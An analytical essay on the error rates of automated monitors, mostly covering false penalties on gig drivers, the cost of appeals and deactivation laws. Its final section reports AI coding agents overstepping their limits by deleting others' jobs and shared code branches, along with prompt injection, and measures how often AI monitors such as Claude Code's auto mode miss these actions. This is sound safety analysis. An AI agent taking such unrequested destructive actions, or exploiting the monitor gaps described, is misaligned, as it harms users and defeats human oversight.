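Article 22, the Platform Work Directive and SB 947 regulate who decides and what the worker learns, but none of them limits how many penalties may be wrong. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires vendors of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. But vendors choose the figure, and it measures the system's accuracy rather than how many penalties are wrong. The Act also requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, but it has no such rule for dismissals.

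An employer could therefore use the monitor from the 10,000-shift example, have a conscientious person review every flag, and comply with all these rules on human involvement, yet still impose 32% of its penalties on innocent workers.

Lawmakers have good reason not to write a single false discovery rate into law, because it varies with the base rate. The share of planted wrong flags that reviewers clear doesn't vary this way. A regulator could set a minimum for that share, higher for dismissals than for lost bonuses, and require employers to have someone independent choose the planted cases.

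## Contesting a penalty and who pays for it

Even careful reviewers uphold some wrong flags. An employer usually corrects a mistaken penalty only if the worker contests it, which takes time and sometimes money. Many workers who did nothing wrong accept the penalty because they would lose more by contesting it than they could expect to win back.

### When a contest is worth the trouble

A worker's *contest cost* is the time, money and lost income that it takes to challenge a penalty. Call this K, let L be the amount that the worker gets back by winning, and let p be the chance of winning. If only money matters, the worker should contest when

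p × L > K

A driver might lose a $15 bonus because of a false flag and need an hour to find the clip, fill in a form and chase a reply. If the driver could have earned $15 in that hour, an appeal with a 50% chance of success would cost $15 and recover $7.50 on average. A driver who was certain to win would only break even. A company could wrongly withhold 1,000 of these bonuses, keep $15,000 and never receive an appeal, so a low number of appeals is no evidence that a monitor makes few mistakes.

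If the company pays for the hour spent contesting only when the worker wins, the driver has an even chance of gaining or losing $15, and so breaks even on average. In general, workers gain on average from contesting under this refund policy when p is greater than K/(K + L). If the company pays for the time whatever the outcome, any chance of winning is enough. Even a driver who broke the rule and has a 5% chance of getting the bonus back then gains 75 cents on average by contesting. English civil courts, by contrast, usually make the loser pay both sides' costs.

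The table shows how likely a worker must be to win for contesting a penalty to be worth the money. In the second example, a suspension has cost the worker $800 in pay, and contesting it costs $200. The company spends $30 defending the first case and $1,000 defending the second.

| Who pays for the contest | $15 bonus | $800 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| The loser pays both sides' costs | 75% | 60% |
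| Each side pays its own costs | Never worth it | 25% |
| The company refunds workers who win | 50% | 20% |
| The company always pays | Any chance | Any chance |

Refunding workers who win encourages those with good cases and discourages those with bad ones, but only if they can judge their chances, which a driver who hasn't seen the clip can't do. A refund also comes too late for people who can't pay upfront. In a survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, included in Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), 44 said they could not cover a $400 emergency.

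Paying all workers for the time they spend contesting penalties leads to more weak contests, which may be acceptable when they are cheap to answer. If each weak contest costs the company $10 to answer, the cost of answering 80 of them equals the value of reversing one wrongful $800 suspension.

In this calculation, p is the chance that the company will reverse its decision, which may be low even when the worker has good evidence. A driver named Chen told the Asian Law Caucus about stopping work to return a phone a customer had left in the car. The customer then accused Chen of blackmail. Chen offered dashcam video to Lyft, but Lyft permanently deactivated Chen, who had invested tens of thousands of dollars in a larger car. This is only Chen's version of events, but if drivers expect nobody to watch their video, few will spend time sending it.

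Individual contests also fail when one fault causes many small losses. If a camera repeatedly misreads a junction and 200 drivers lose $15 each, they lose $3,000 in total, but none of them has enough at stake to contest the penalty. A union can bring one contest for all of them. The employer can also reverse every penalty with the same cause as soon as one driver wins.

### Charging whoever can prevent the error

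The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. The worker is seldom the one who can most cheaply avoid a monitor's mistakes. A driver can keep an insurance document up to date and leave the camera uncovered, but can't retrain the model or change its threshold.

The *2021 Annual Narrative Report* of Drivers Union, a nonprofit that represents drivers in Seattle, describes a couple who bought a $50,000 car to drive for a platform in shifts. A mechanic wrote the car's model year as 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form, and the platform deactivated the account for fraudulent documents. The couple explained the error and sent a corrected form, but the platform replied that its decision was final. The mechanic could have prevented this by checking one digit, and the platform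 by asking for a new form before it alleged fraud. Platforms see thousands of such forms, so they are well placed to learn which discrepancies are usually typing errors. ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* reports that Uber apologised to a driver in the Chicago area after mistakenly flagging her paper provisional licence as fraudulent.

A company that has to pay for each wrongful penalty has a reason to raise its threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 shifts, suppose that every flag leads to a penalty and each missed violation costs the company $100. The table shows its total cost at each of the three thresholds, and if it penalises nobody.

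| Charge per wrongful penalty | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | No penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | **$300** | $1,000 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 | $2,775 | **$1,990** | $4,150 | $10,000 |
| $20 | $10,200 | $4,960 | **$4,600** | $10,000 |
| $250 | $124,050 | $50,500 | $11,500 | **$10,000** |

The cheapest option in each row is in bold. Without a charge, the company prefers the low threshold, which penalises 495 innocent workers to catch seven more violations than the middle one. A charge of about $2.40 is enough to make it choose the middle threshold, and one of about $18 makes it choose the high one. Above $200, the company stops using the monitor for penalties.

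These figures assume that the company pays for every wrongful penalty. If workers successfully contest only a tenth of them, a $20 charge costs the company an average of $2 per mistake, and the low threshold is again the cheapest. To restore the incentive, the charge for each proven mistake would have to be $200. Polinsky and Shavell recommend using the same kind of multiplication to set punitive damages when people who cause harm often escape paying for it.

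If a company has to pay a high charge for each contest it loses, it can also save money by making penalties harder to contest. If it hides the appeal form and halves the number of successful contests, it halves its bill. It is therefore better to base most of the charge on independent random audits, which also find wrongful penalties that nobody contests. The worker should receive the lost pay and the cost of contesting, and the rest can go into a fund that helps other workers. If workers kept the whole multiplied charge, even those with a poor case would have a good reason to contest.

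The employer should normally pay the worker even when the vendor's software caused the mistake, because the worker has no contract with the vendor. The employer can negotiate for the vendor to reimburse these payments. If a vendor refuses to cover any errors, the employer can take that into account when judging how reliable the product is.

### What overturn rates leave out

The cost of contesting a penalty affects who appeals, so it also affects the overturn rate. The middle threshold leads to 288 penalties, of which 198 are wrong. This example assumes that innocent workers win 60% of their contests and guilty workers win 10%. If contesting is free and everyone does it, the company reverses 119 wrongful penalties and nine correct ones, for an overturn rate of 44%.

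Now the company makes contests more expensive. All of the guilty workers and half of the innocent ones stop contesting. Of the 99 workers who still contest, 59 win, so the overturn rate rises to 60%, although only half as many innocent workers get their money back. The share of penalties that were wrong stays at 69%.

Overturn rates also exclude cases that workers aren't allowed to contest. Washington State's agreement with Uber, which created a formal appeals process, doesn't cover deactivations for sexual harassment, assault, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence, according to GeekWire. Some of these are among the most serious accusations a driver can face, and a false one may depend on a single passenger's word or a fraud-detection system. The overturn rate under the agreement doesn't measure how often these accusations are wrong, though there may be good reasons to handle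 them separately.

### Two very different success rates in New York

In October 2025 the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group, published an analysis of 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers whom the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had surveyed. Wishnia reports in *NYC App-Based Drivers* that 154 of them had appealed to Uber and 86 to Lyft. When surveyed, 95% of those who had appealed to Uber and 98% of those who had appealed to Lyft were still deactivated.

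The Independent Drivers Guild, which also represents drivers, responded that it had got more than 4,000 New York drivers reinstated in the previous year, or 90% of the cases it opened. According to Khafagy (2025), in *Uber-Backed Group Opposes Bill to Protect Drivers From Unfair Deactivations*, the Guild helped create Uber's review panel in 2016 and has received significant funding from Uber, though neither has disclosed how much.

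The two organisations are rivals, and both had an interest in their figures because the city council was considering a bill on deactivations, which the Alliance supported and the Guild opposed. Both figures could still be accurate, because they describe different drivers.

The Alliance surveyed people who had been deactivated, and a driver who had won an appeal within a week and gone back to work had little reason to answer. The Guild counts the cases it opened. It says many "permanent" deactivations result from late vehicle inspections or missing licence paperwork, which drivers can fix. It told Wishnia that false accusations by passengers are harder to deal with. Uber's panel doesn't accept drivers accused of anything related to safety, and Uber makes the final decision on those it does accept.

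One group of drivers could produce both results, as in this hypothetical example. Of 1,000 drivers who appeal, 800 have paperwork problems and 200 face complaints from passengers. In the first group 720 get their accounts back, and in the second 20 do, so the true overturn rate is 74%. An organisation that handles only the paperwork cases would report that 90% succeed. A survey that reaches half of the 260 drivers who are still locked out, but only 1% of the 740 who have returned to work, would find that about 95% of its respondents are still locked out.

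The Guild's total is also hard to reconcile with Uber's figures. Uber said it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, which Wishnia estimates at about 1,500 people. At that rate, it would take more than a year to deactivate 4,000 drivers, let alone reinstate them. Uber couldn't confirm the Guild's total and said it might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. The total may also include temporary lockouts.

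Drivers Union's records show that it represented 479 drivers in Seattle in the second half of 2021. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27% of these cases, and document problems for 18%. Only 14% involved an allegation of egregious misconduct. Among everyone who came to it, Drivers Union identified 560 deactivations that it considered unwarranted, and 140 accounts were active again by the end of the year. These figures don't give an overturn rate, because some cases were probably still open and Drivers Union itself decided which deactivations were unwarranted.

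In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, 40 of the 127 workers had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of the 40 said that the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of a high error rate. The survey included workers who had never been deactivated, unlike the New York survey, which covered only deactivated drivers. But it probably missed many who had been permanently deactivated and had left the industry, which would inflate the share who were cleared. On the other hand, some innocent workers may never have been cleared.

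Human Rights Watch did not select the workers at random and cautions that the results can't be generalised. Even in a random sample of 40, a result near one half would be consistent with a true share of about a third to just over 60%. The survey does show that a fair number of respondents were wrongfully deactivated.

New York City could collect much better evidence. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026) would let the city require platforms to report how many drivers they deactivated, how many contested it informally or in arbitration, and how the arbitrations ended. If the city also asked for outcomes by type of accusation, it could distinguish deactivations over expired documents from those over disputed complaints. However, a court has blocked the law that these rules depend on.

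### Who pays for the contest

Amazon Flex drivers deliver parcels in their own cars. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that a deactivated driver whose appeal to Amazon had failed could take the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, for a $200 fee. Few drivers paid it. A driver who expects to recover $800 by winning and has no other costs needs a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Seattle instead requires covered companies to pay the city 10 cents per order or service, under an ordinance on app-based work in force since January 2025. The companies must also have a procedure for challenging a deactivation, and in most cases must give workers notice and the records behind the decision. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a worker should use the company's procedure within 90 days of the notice. The worker can sue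 once the company has replied, or 14 days after submitting the challenge.

The fee spreads the cost of enforcement over every order, but it doesn't encourage accuracy, because a platform that never makes a mistake pays as much as one that makes hundreds if they deliver the same number of meals. Until June 2027, Seattle can investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, not whether it had a permissible reason for the deactivation. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 249 workers asked the city about the law. City staff helped more than 30 get their accounts back and made companies repeat the procedure in more than 20 cases, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026).

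Uber and Instacart sued, arguing that the ordinance compels speech and is too vague. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to block the ordinance. The judges held that it regulates conduct, namely unwarranted deactivations, rather than protected speech, and that it gives companies fair notice of what they may do. The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so it doesn't end the case. The city's account of the decision doesn't mention the 10-cent fee. The companies then asked the court to reconsider, and the city opposed the request, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

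Washington State pays Drivers Union to run a resource centre that, among other services, represents rideshare drivers in eligible appeals. The first contract was worth $5.4 million over two years and covered an estimated 85,000 drivers, or about $32 per driver a year, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Selects Operator for Rideshare Driver Resource Center* (2022). If drivers earn $40,000 a year, the centre would cover its annual cost by restoring a year's work to 68 drivers who would otherwise have lost it.

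An Uber driver in Washington state can appeal after losing access for at least three consecutive days. The driver and Uber first have 30 days to try to settle the dispute themselves. If they fail, Uber has to show just cause in a formal process with a third party, and it has to pay lost earnings to drivers who win, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*. A centre that handles many cases can recognise a recurring error that a driver with only their own letter could not.

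Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, people who post online can take a moderation dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, for free or for a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the user loses, they don't owe the platform anything unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, opened in 2024, charging platforms €95 per case and users a refundable €5. A creator who has lost €15 in income from a removed video needs only a 25% chance of winning to justify risking €5, if the form takes no time. Because the platform pays €95 for a dispute over €15, it has a reason to correct obvious mistakes before they reach the Centre, but it also has to pay when its decision was right.

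According to the European Commission, the certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and reversed the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Like other overturn rates, this one covers only the decisions people disputed, and those taken to these bodies are a tiny fraction of all moderation decisions. Some reversals happen by default because the platform doesn't supply the disputed content, so they don't show that its decision was wrong.

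The bodies' decisions aren't binding either. If a platform carries out only half of the decisions it loses, a creator with a 60% chance of winning has a 30% chance of getting the video back. The Act forbids linking the pay of the people who decide cases to the outcome, but a body that depends on case fees still benefits if users think it is likely to rule in their favour.

### New York's law and the burden of proof

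New York City's Local Law 52 of 2026 would have gone further than Seattle's ordinance by making Uber and Lyft prove that a deactivation was justified. amNewYork reports that the council passed the law over the former mayor's veto in January, and that drivers could either try to settle with the company or ask the city to investigate. The company would need just cause, a legal requirement or a genuine economic reason to deactivate a driver, and would usually have to give 14 days' notice.

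The side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a passenger reports that a driver shouted at her, the driver denies it and nobody recorded the trip, the driver will lose only if required to prove innocence. The burden also affects who collects evidence. A platform that has to prove its case has a reason to save the route data and interview both people, while the driver usually has no access to the data and no way to contact the passenger.

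Uber sued New York City in June, and Lyft did so about a day later. *Uber Sues New York City Over 'Reckless' Driver Protection Law* (Stempel, 2026) reports Uber's arguments that 14 days' notice would give drivers a chance to retaliate against passengers, that disclosing reports of abuse would violate passengers' privacy, and that officials would have to assume deactivations were unjust. The danger to passengers is real, and on 1 June Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco that accused drivers of sexual misconduct.

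The law's exceptions address much of the objection about notice. Under the city's proposed rules, a platform could deactivate a driver immediately for egregious misconduct, account sharing, repeated fraud or an unreasonable safety risk. It could also block any driver for up to 72 hours, which would not count as a deactivation if the blocks totalled less than 168 hours in a year. If the platform reasonably believed that the driver would harm passengers, it could black out identifying details, but an arbitrator or court could ask to see the full text.

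The objection to the burden of proof is harder to answer. Assaults in cars seldom have witnesses, so a platform that must prove every accusation will have to take back some guilty drivers, while one that needs no proof will permanently exclude some innocent ones. As with the drowsy driver, the platform can address the immediate danger before making a final decision. It can block the account at once, pay the driver during a short investigation and, if the evidence remains inconclusive, require a recording dashcam as a condition of returning. This would cost money and reduce passengers' privacy, and it would still be too lenient for some accusations.

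On 21 July 2026, a week before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge blocked the city from enforcing it while the lawsuits continue. Judge Gregory Woods wrote that the companies were likely to show that the law severely impaired their contracts and protected only "a narrow class of drivers" (Wiessner, 2026, *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law Requiring Notice Before Firing*). In his view, the Constitution requires a broader social or economic interest to justify such an impairment. This doesn't directly contradict the Seattle decision, which was about speech and vagueness. But under his reasoning, a platform benefits from deactivating few drivers, whether or not it had good grounds for deactivating them.

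Unions have asked the federal appeals court in New York to lift the block (Law360, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*), which was still in place in early November. By then, Uber, Instacart and Amazon had also sued over Local Law 34, a similar law for delivery workers due to take effect in January 2027 (Lebowitz, 2026, *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections*). Instacart says it deactivated about 5% of its workers in the past year, or roughly 600 people, and Amazon says the rate for Flex was 2.9%, or about 2,100 people. If both companies met the illustrative standard of 95% correct penalties, about 135 of those 2,700 people would have lost access wrongly.

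| Scheme | Who pays | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Flex arbitration, as reported in 2021 | The driver pays $200 to start | Normally the driver, who brings the claim |
| Seattle | Companies pay 10 cents per order | The company has to provide the records behind most deactivations |
| Washington State, agreement with Uber | A state-contracted centre represents the driver | Uber has to show just cause |
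| New York City, Local Law 52 (blocked) | The city investigates complaints | The company has to show just cause |
| EU, Article 21 | Mainly the platform | The Act sets no burden of proof |

Even if Local Law 52 takes effect, most drivers who sue on their own would end up in arbitration, because the law doesn't override the arbitration clauses in their contracts with Uber and Lyft. Drivers who complain to the city would avoid arbitration, but the city would need enough staff to take up their cases.

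### Proving that the computer was wrong

Workers often can't tell whether software contributed to a decision. In July 2026, 26 people asked a federal court in California to stop Meta from finalising their layoffs. They argued that Meta had used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off, and had targeted them for having disabilities or taking medical or family leave. Judge William Orrick refused, writing that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened", as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026) reports.

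A layoff isn't a penalty for breaking a rule, and the judge was deciding only whether to stop the layoffs temporarily. But a worker who suspects a false flag has the same problem. To get the records, the worker may first need enough evidence to bring a case, and most of that evidence is in the records. The Meta workers are also bound by arbitration agreements, so they can't bring a class action. Since arbitration is confidential, a worker who proves that a tool is faulty may not be able to tell colleagues.

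The British Post Office case shows how much harm this can do over many years. From 1999 the Post Office required sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up these shortfalls and prosecuted about 700 people for theft, false accounting or fraud. It told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems.

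Until 2000, anyone who used computer records as evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and the courts went back to presuming that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault therefore had to produce evidence of it, while Fujitsu held the record of known errors.

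Courts that apply this presumption confuse two of the rates from the example of 10,000 shifts. If a system handles ten million transactions and creates a false shortfall in one out of every 100,000, it is right 99.999% of the time but still produces 100 false shortfalls. If dishonest staff cause 50 real ones, two out of three shortfalls are false. A court that sees only the shortfalls, and presumes that the system is reliable because it usually works, will convict mostly innocent people.

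Contesting a shortfall could also ruin someone. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire and had no lawyer at the trial, to repay about £26,000 and pay £321,000 in costs, and he went bankrupt. If the loser must pay the winner's costs, someone facing those sums would need about a 93% chance of winning for fighting to make financial sense, even without counting their own time.

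It took a group action by 555 claimants to establish, in December 2019, that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. They settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took about £46 million, leaving them roughly £20,000 each. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024. Separate compensation schemes have since paid much more than the settlement.

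In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had proposed a replacement in 2020. Under their proposal, anyone relying on a computer's records would first disclose its known faults, error logs and audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the records were reliable.

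The same procedure would suit disputes over monitors. Before relying on a flag, an employer could disclose the monitor's tested false-positive rate, its recent updates, and how many similar flags the employer had reversed. New York's proposed rules contain a version of this. The platform would have to give a deactivated driver the relevant customer complaints and driving data, a log of everything it withheld, and the number of other drivers it had deactivated, or only disciplined, for similar conduct. A driver could use those numbers to show that the company usually gives a warning for such conduct.

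In their lawsuit over Local Law 34, Uber argued that explaining its fraud decisions would teach couriers how to evade detection, and Instacart argued that even limited detail could reveal which customer had complained. A platform can avoid most of these risks by showing sensitive material only to an arbitrator or a driver's representative who has agreed to keep it confidential. Neither objection justifies withholding the date of an alleged incident when the date wouldn't identify anyone. In the New York survey, 42% of the drivers whom Uber had deactivated over customer complaints said the company hadn't told them when the incidents happened.

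Public enforcement, such as the Dutch fine against Uber or California's SB 947, can work without a worker having to prove an error, but it doesn't decide whether a particular driver did what the monitor recorded.

### Pay during the dispute

A worker who wins an appeal may still lose a great deal while waiting. In the New York survey, driving was the main source of income for 95% of respondents, and 88% had bought a car for it. Wishnia reports that one of them, Saif Aizah, told a press conference he had lost more than half his income after Uber deactivated him. He couldn't pay that month's $2,600 rent and was filing for bankruptcy.

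Back pay compensates a worker after a successful contest. New York's proposed rules would count tips toward back pay, but exclude a driver's first 30 days on the platform and all deactivations from before the law took effect. If the company had good grounds but gave late or incomplete notice, the driver would get $500 and no reinstatement. Back pay needs to reflect what the person would have earned. One driver quoted by Entrepreneur got back onto a platform after five days and received $150 for lost wages, or $30 a day.

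Back pay makes contests more worthwhile the longer they take, because L grows each week. But it arrives too late to cover this month's rent, and it makes delay expensive only for a company that expects to lose. If the company pays the worker during the investigation, it has a reason to finish every case quickly, including those it expects to win.

Interim pay has a cost, because guilty workers receive it too. If each of the roughly 1,500 drivers whom Uber permanently deactivates in New York in six months received $200 a day for 15 days, the total would be $4.5 million, or about $56 for each of the city's 80,000 or so rideshare drivers. That seems affordable for a company with Uber's revenue. Interim pay would also attract people who open an account in order to be suspended, but requiring drivers to work for a minimum period before they qualify, or basing the pay on their recent earnings,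 would prevent most of this.

New York's proposed rules don't include interim pay. They give the driver and the company 15 days to settle a dispute informally, but the driver stays deactivated during that time unless both agree otherwise. A company that misses the deadline for a good reason isn't penalised. Washington's informal stage lasts up to 30 days. At $800 a week, a driver could lose more than $3,400 in that time, before a third party has looked at the case.

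Deadlines should be stricter for the company than for the worker, since the company already has the evidence and decided when to act. The worker's time to appeal should start when they receive the records behind the penalty, because a driver can't answer a deactivation that hasn't been explained. If the company misses its deadline, it could start paying the worker automatically, or restore the account unless there is a serious safety risk.

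Workers need some protection from short suspensions too. Under the proposed New York rules, a platform could block a driver for 70 hours twice a year without triggering the notice requirements for deactivations. Two mistaken suspensions of that length could cost a driver six days' income, and the driver would have even less reason to contest either one than to contest a dismissal. If platforms automatically repaid lost income whenever an investigation found nothing, drivers would not need to contest most of these suspensions.

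## AI monitors that oversee other AI agents

Companies also run monitors on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files and using other programs. The monitor, usually another AI model, reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. It can block an action, pause the agent or report it to a person. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, describes this arrangement as typical.

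Agents can do damage while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads, and a badly trained model could pursue a goal of its own.

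### Error rates in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users agreed 93% of the time. In "auto mode", a monitor decides instead. The agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because the user can undo the edits. Most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to the monitor.

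A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, a slower check reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both steps:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

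The slower check removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions (95% interval about 8% to 30%). It may also be too low, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. The false-block rate comes from a much larger sample, but all of it is from Anthropic employees, whose projects may not resemble other people's.

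In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as permission. For example, a request that an agent "clean up" a proposed code change isn't permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in an outside test built from 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were file edits, which the monitor never checks. Ambiguous cases are also harder than typical ones, so 81% is no better than 17% as an estimate for ordinary use. But an operator needs to know what share of all harmful actions the system stops, including those it never checks.

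### Compared with the person it replaces

An AI monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions may still be better than a person clicking "approve". In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers did coding tasks and approved the agent's actions as they went (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). At one point a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one on the screen. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

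The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But real Claude Code users don't seem much more careful, since they approve 97% of permission requests. The August article also gives no new false-positive rate to go with the 89%, which is a bigger gap.

Having a person check the commands that auto mode allowed would have added very little protection in this experiment. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A reviewer with more time or better information might do much better.

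Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

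### A million actions a day

Computer security researchers faced the base-rate problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered software that searches computer logs for signs of break-ins. He imagined a small installation that each day produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins. Each break-in leaves traces in ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is evidence of a break-in.

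Even if the software catches every break-in, only two-thirds of its alarms are real when its false-positive rate is about one in 100,000. If it catches only 70% of break-ins at the same false-positive rate, that share falls to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records while break-ins were unlikely to increase as quickly.

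A company's AI agents can easily take a million actions a day. Suppose ten of those actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If people spend five minutes reviewing each alert, the reviews take about 84 hours a day, the work of more than ten full-time employees.

Now the company adds a second automated check, which keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about 58 alerts, of which 14% are real. The last row of the table shows the result of adding a third check with the same rates.

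| Checks before a person looks | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Two | 8.1 | 50 | 14% | 4.8 hours |
| Three | 7.3 | 2.5 | 74% | 49 minutes |

These rates are realistic for a second check. Anthropic's slower check keeps about 5% of the fast filter's false blocks and, on the 52 real cases, about 89% of the correct ones. But each check also discards some real alerts, so the share of harmful actions reported to a person falls from 90% to 81% and then to 73%.

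The third row is optimistic because it assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) point out in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If one such model mistakes a routine backup for a data leak, another model with similar training may well do the same. The third check then confirms most of the errors that the second missed, and uses more computing time without making the alerts much more reliable.

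OpenAI monitors agents inside the company with several layers of checks, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The lowest layer consists of probes that check the numerical activity inside the model for warning signs. The layers above it are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond at the end. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

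### Lessons from monitoring workers that still apply

Even when error rates are low, errors accumulate for agents as they do for delivery drivers, but faster, because an agent can take 500 actions in an afternoon. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Over 500 actions, the chance is 87%.

This makes it easy to misread the number of blocks. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work". But if the false-positive rate is 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks could account for Gusto's entire figure. Somebody would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out.

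Human reviewers also get tired of approving an agent's actions. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's detection rate did not change with session length. Axelsson cites research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggests that most of them would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. In the example above, 86% of the alerts are still false after two checks, so a reviewer may start to dismiss them all, including the real ones, which is as dangerous as deferring to the monitor.

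Operators also need separate thresholds for pausing an agent and for restricting it permanently. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm from ordinary security software is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the alarms makes the software useless. The paper proposes policies that use waiting times to decide how to respond.

The cost-ratio rule sets very different thresholds for a block and a lasting restriction. Suppose a false block wastes ten cents of computing and an average harmful action costs $1,000. Blocking is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.01%. In the million-action example, blocking all 1,009 flagged actions would waste $100 and prevent $9,000 of harm, even though fewer than one in 100 of the blocks would be correct.

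Suppose the company is also considering whether to suspend an agent's access to a customer database for a month. If suspending access costs $5,000 in lost work when the agent is safe, and leaving it in place costs $20,000 when the agent is unsafe, the company has to be at least 20% sure that the agent is unsafe before suspending access. An alert would meet that threshold after passing three independent checks, but not after one (0.9% likely to be real) or two (14%).

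When a monitor blocks an action, the agent often tries something similar, so three blocks in a row may be the same mistake repeated, as three flags from the same blind junction may be. The operator shouldn't count them separately toward the 20%.

The cost of a false block also depends on the threshold. Harmful actions make up 0.001% of the total in this example, so a threshold of 0.01% blocks any action at least ten times as likely to be harmful as the average action. If many harmless alternatives also exceed the threshold, the agent will run out of things to try, and the false block will cost the company the value of the whole task instead of ten cents. The company should therefore measure how often blocked agents still finish their tasks.

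### What changes when the monitor watches software

An AI agent loses no income when a monitor wrongly blocks it, which is the main reason to accept a far higher false discovery rate for blocked actions than for suspended drivers. This reason no longer applies when the consequences reach a person. If a platform responds to flags on an agent by closing the account of the freelance programmer who runs it, the programmer loses income just as a suspended driver does. An employer might also discipline someone whose agent is flagged too often. When flags lead to penalties on people like these, the monitor has to meet the stricter standard that applies to suspending drivers.

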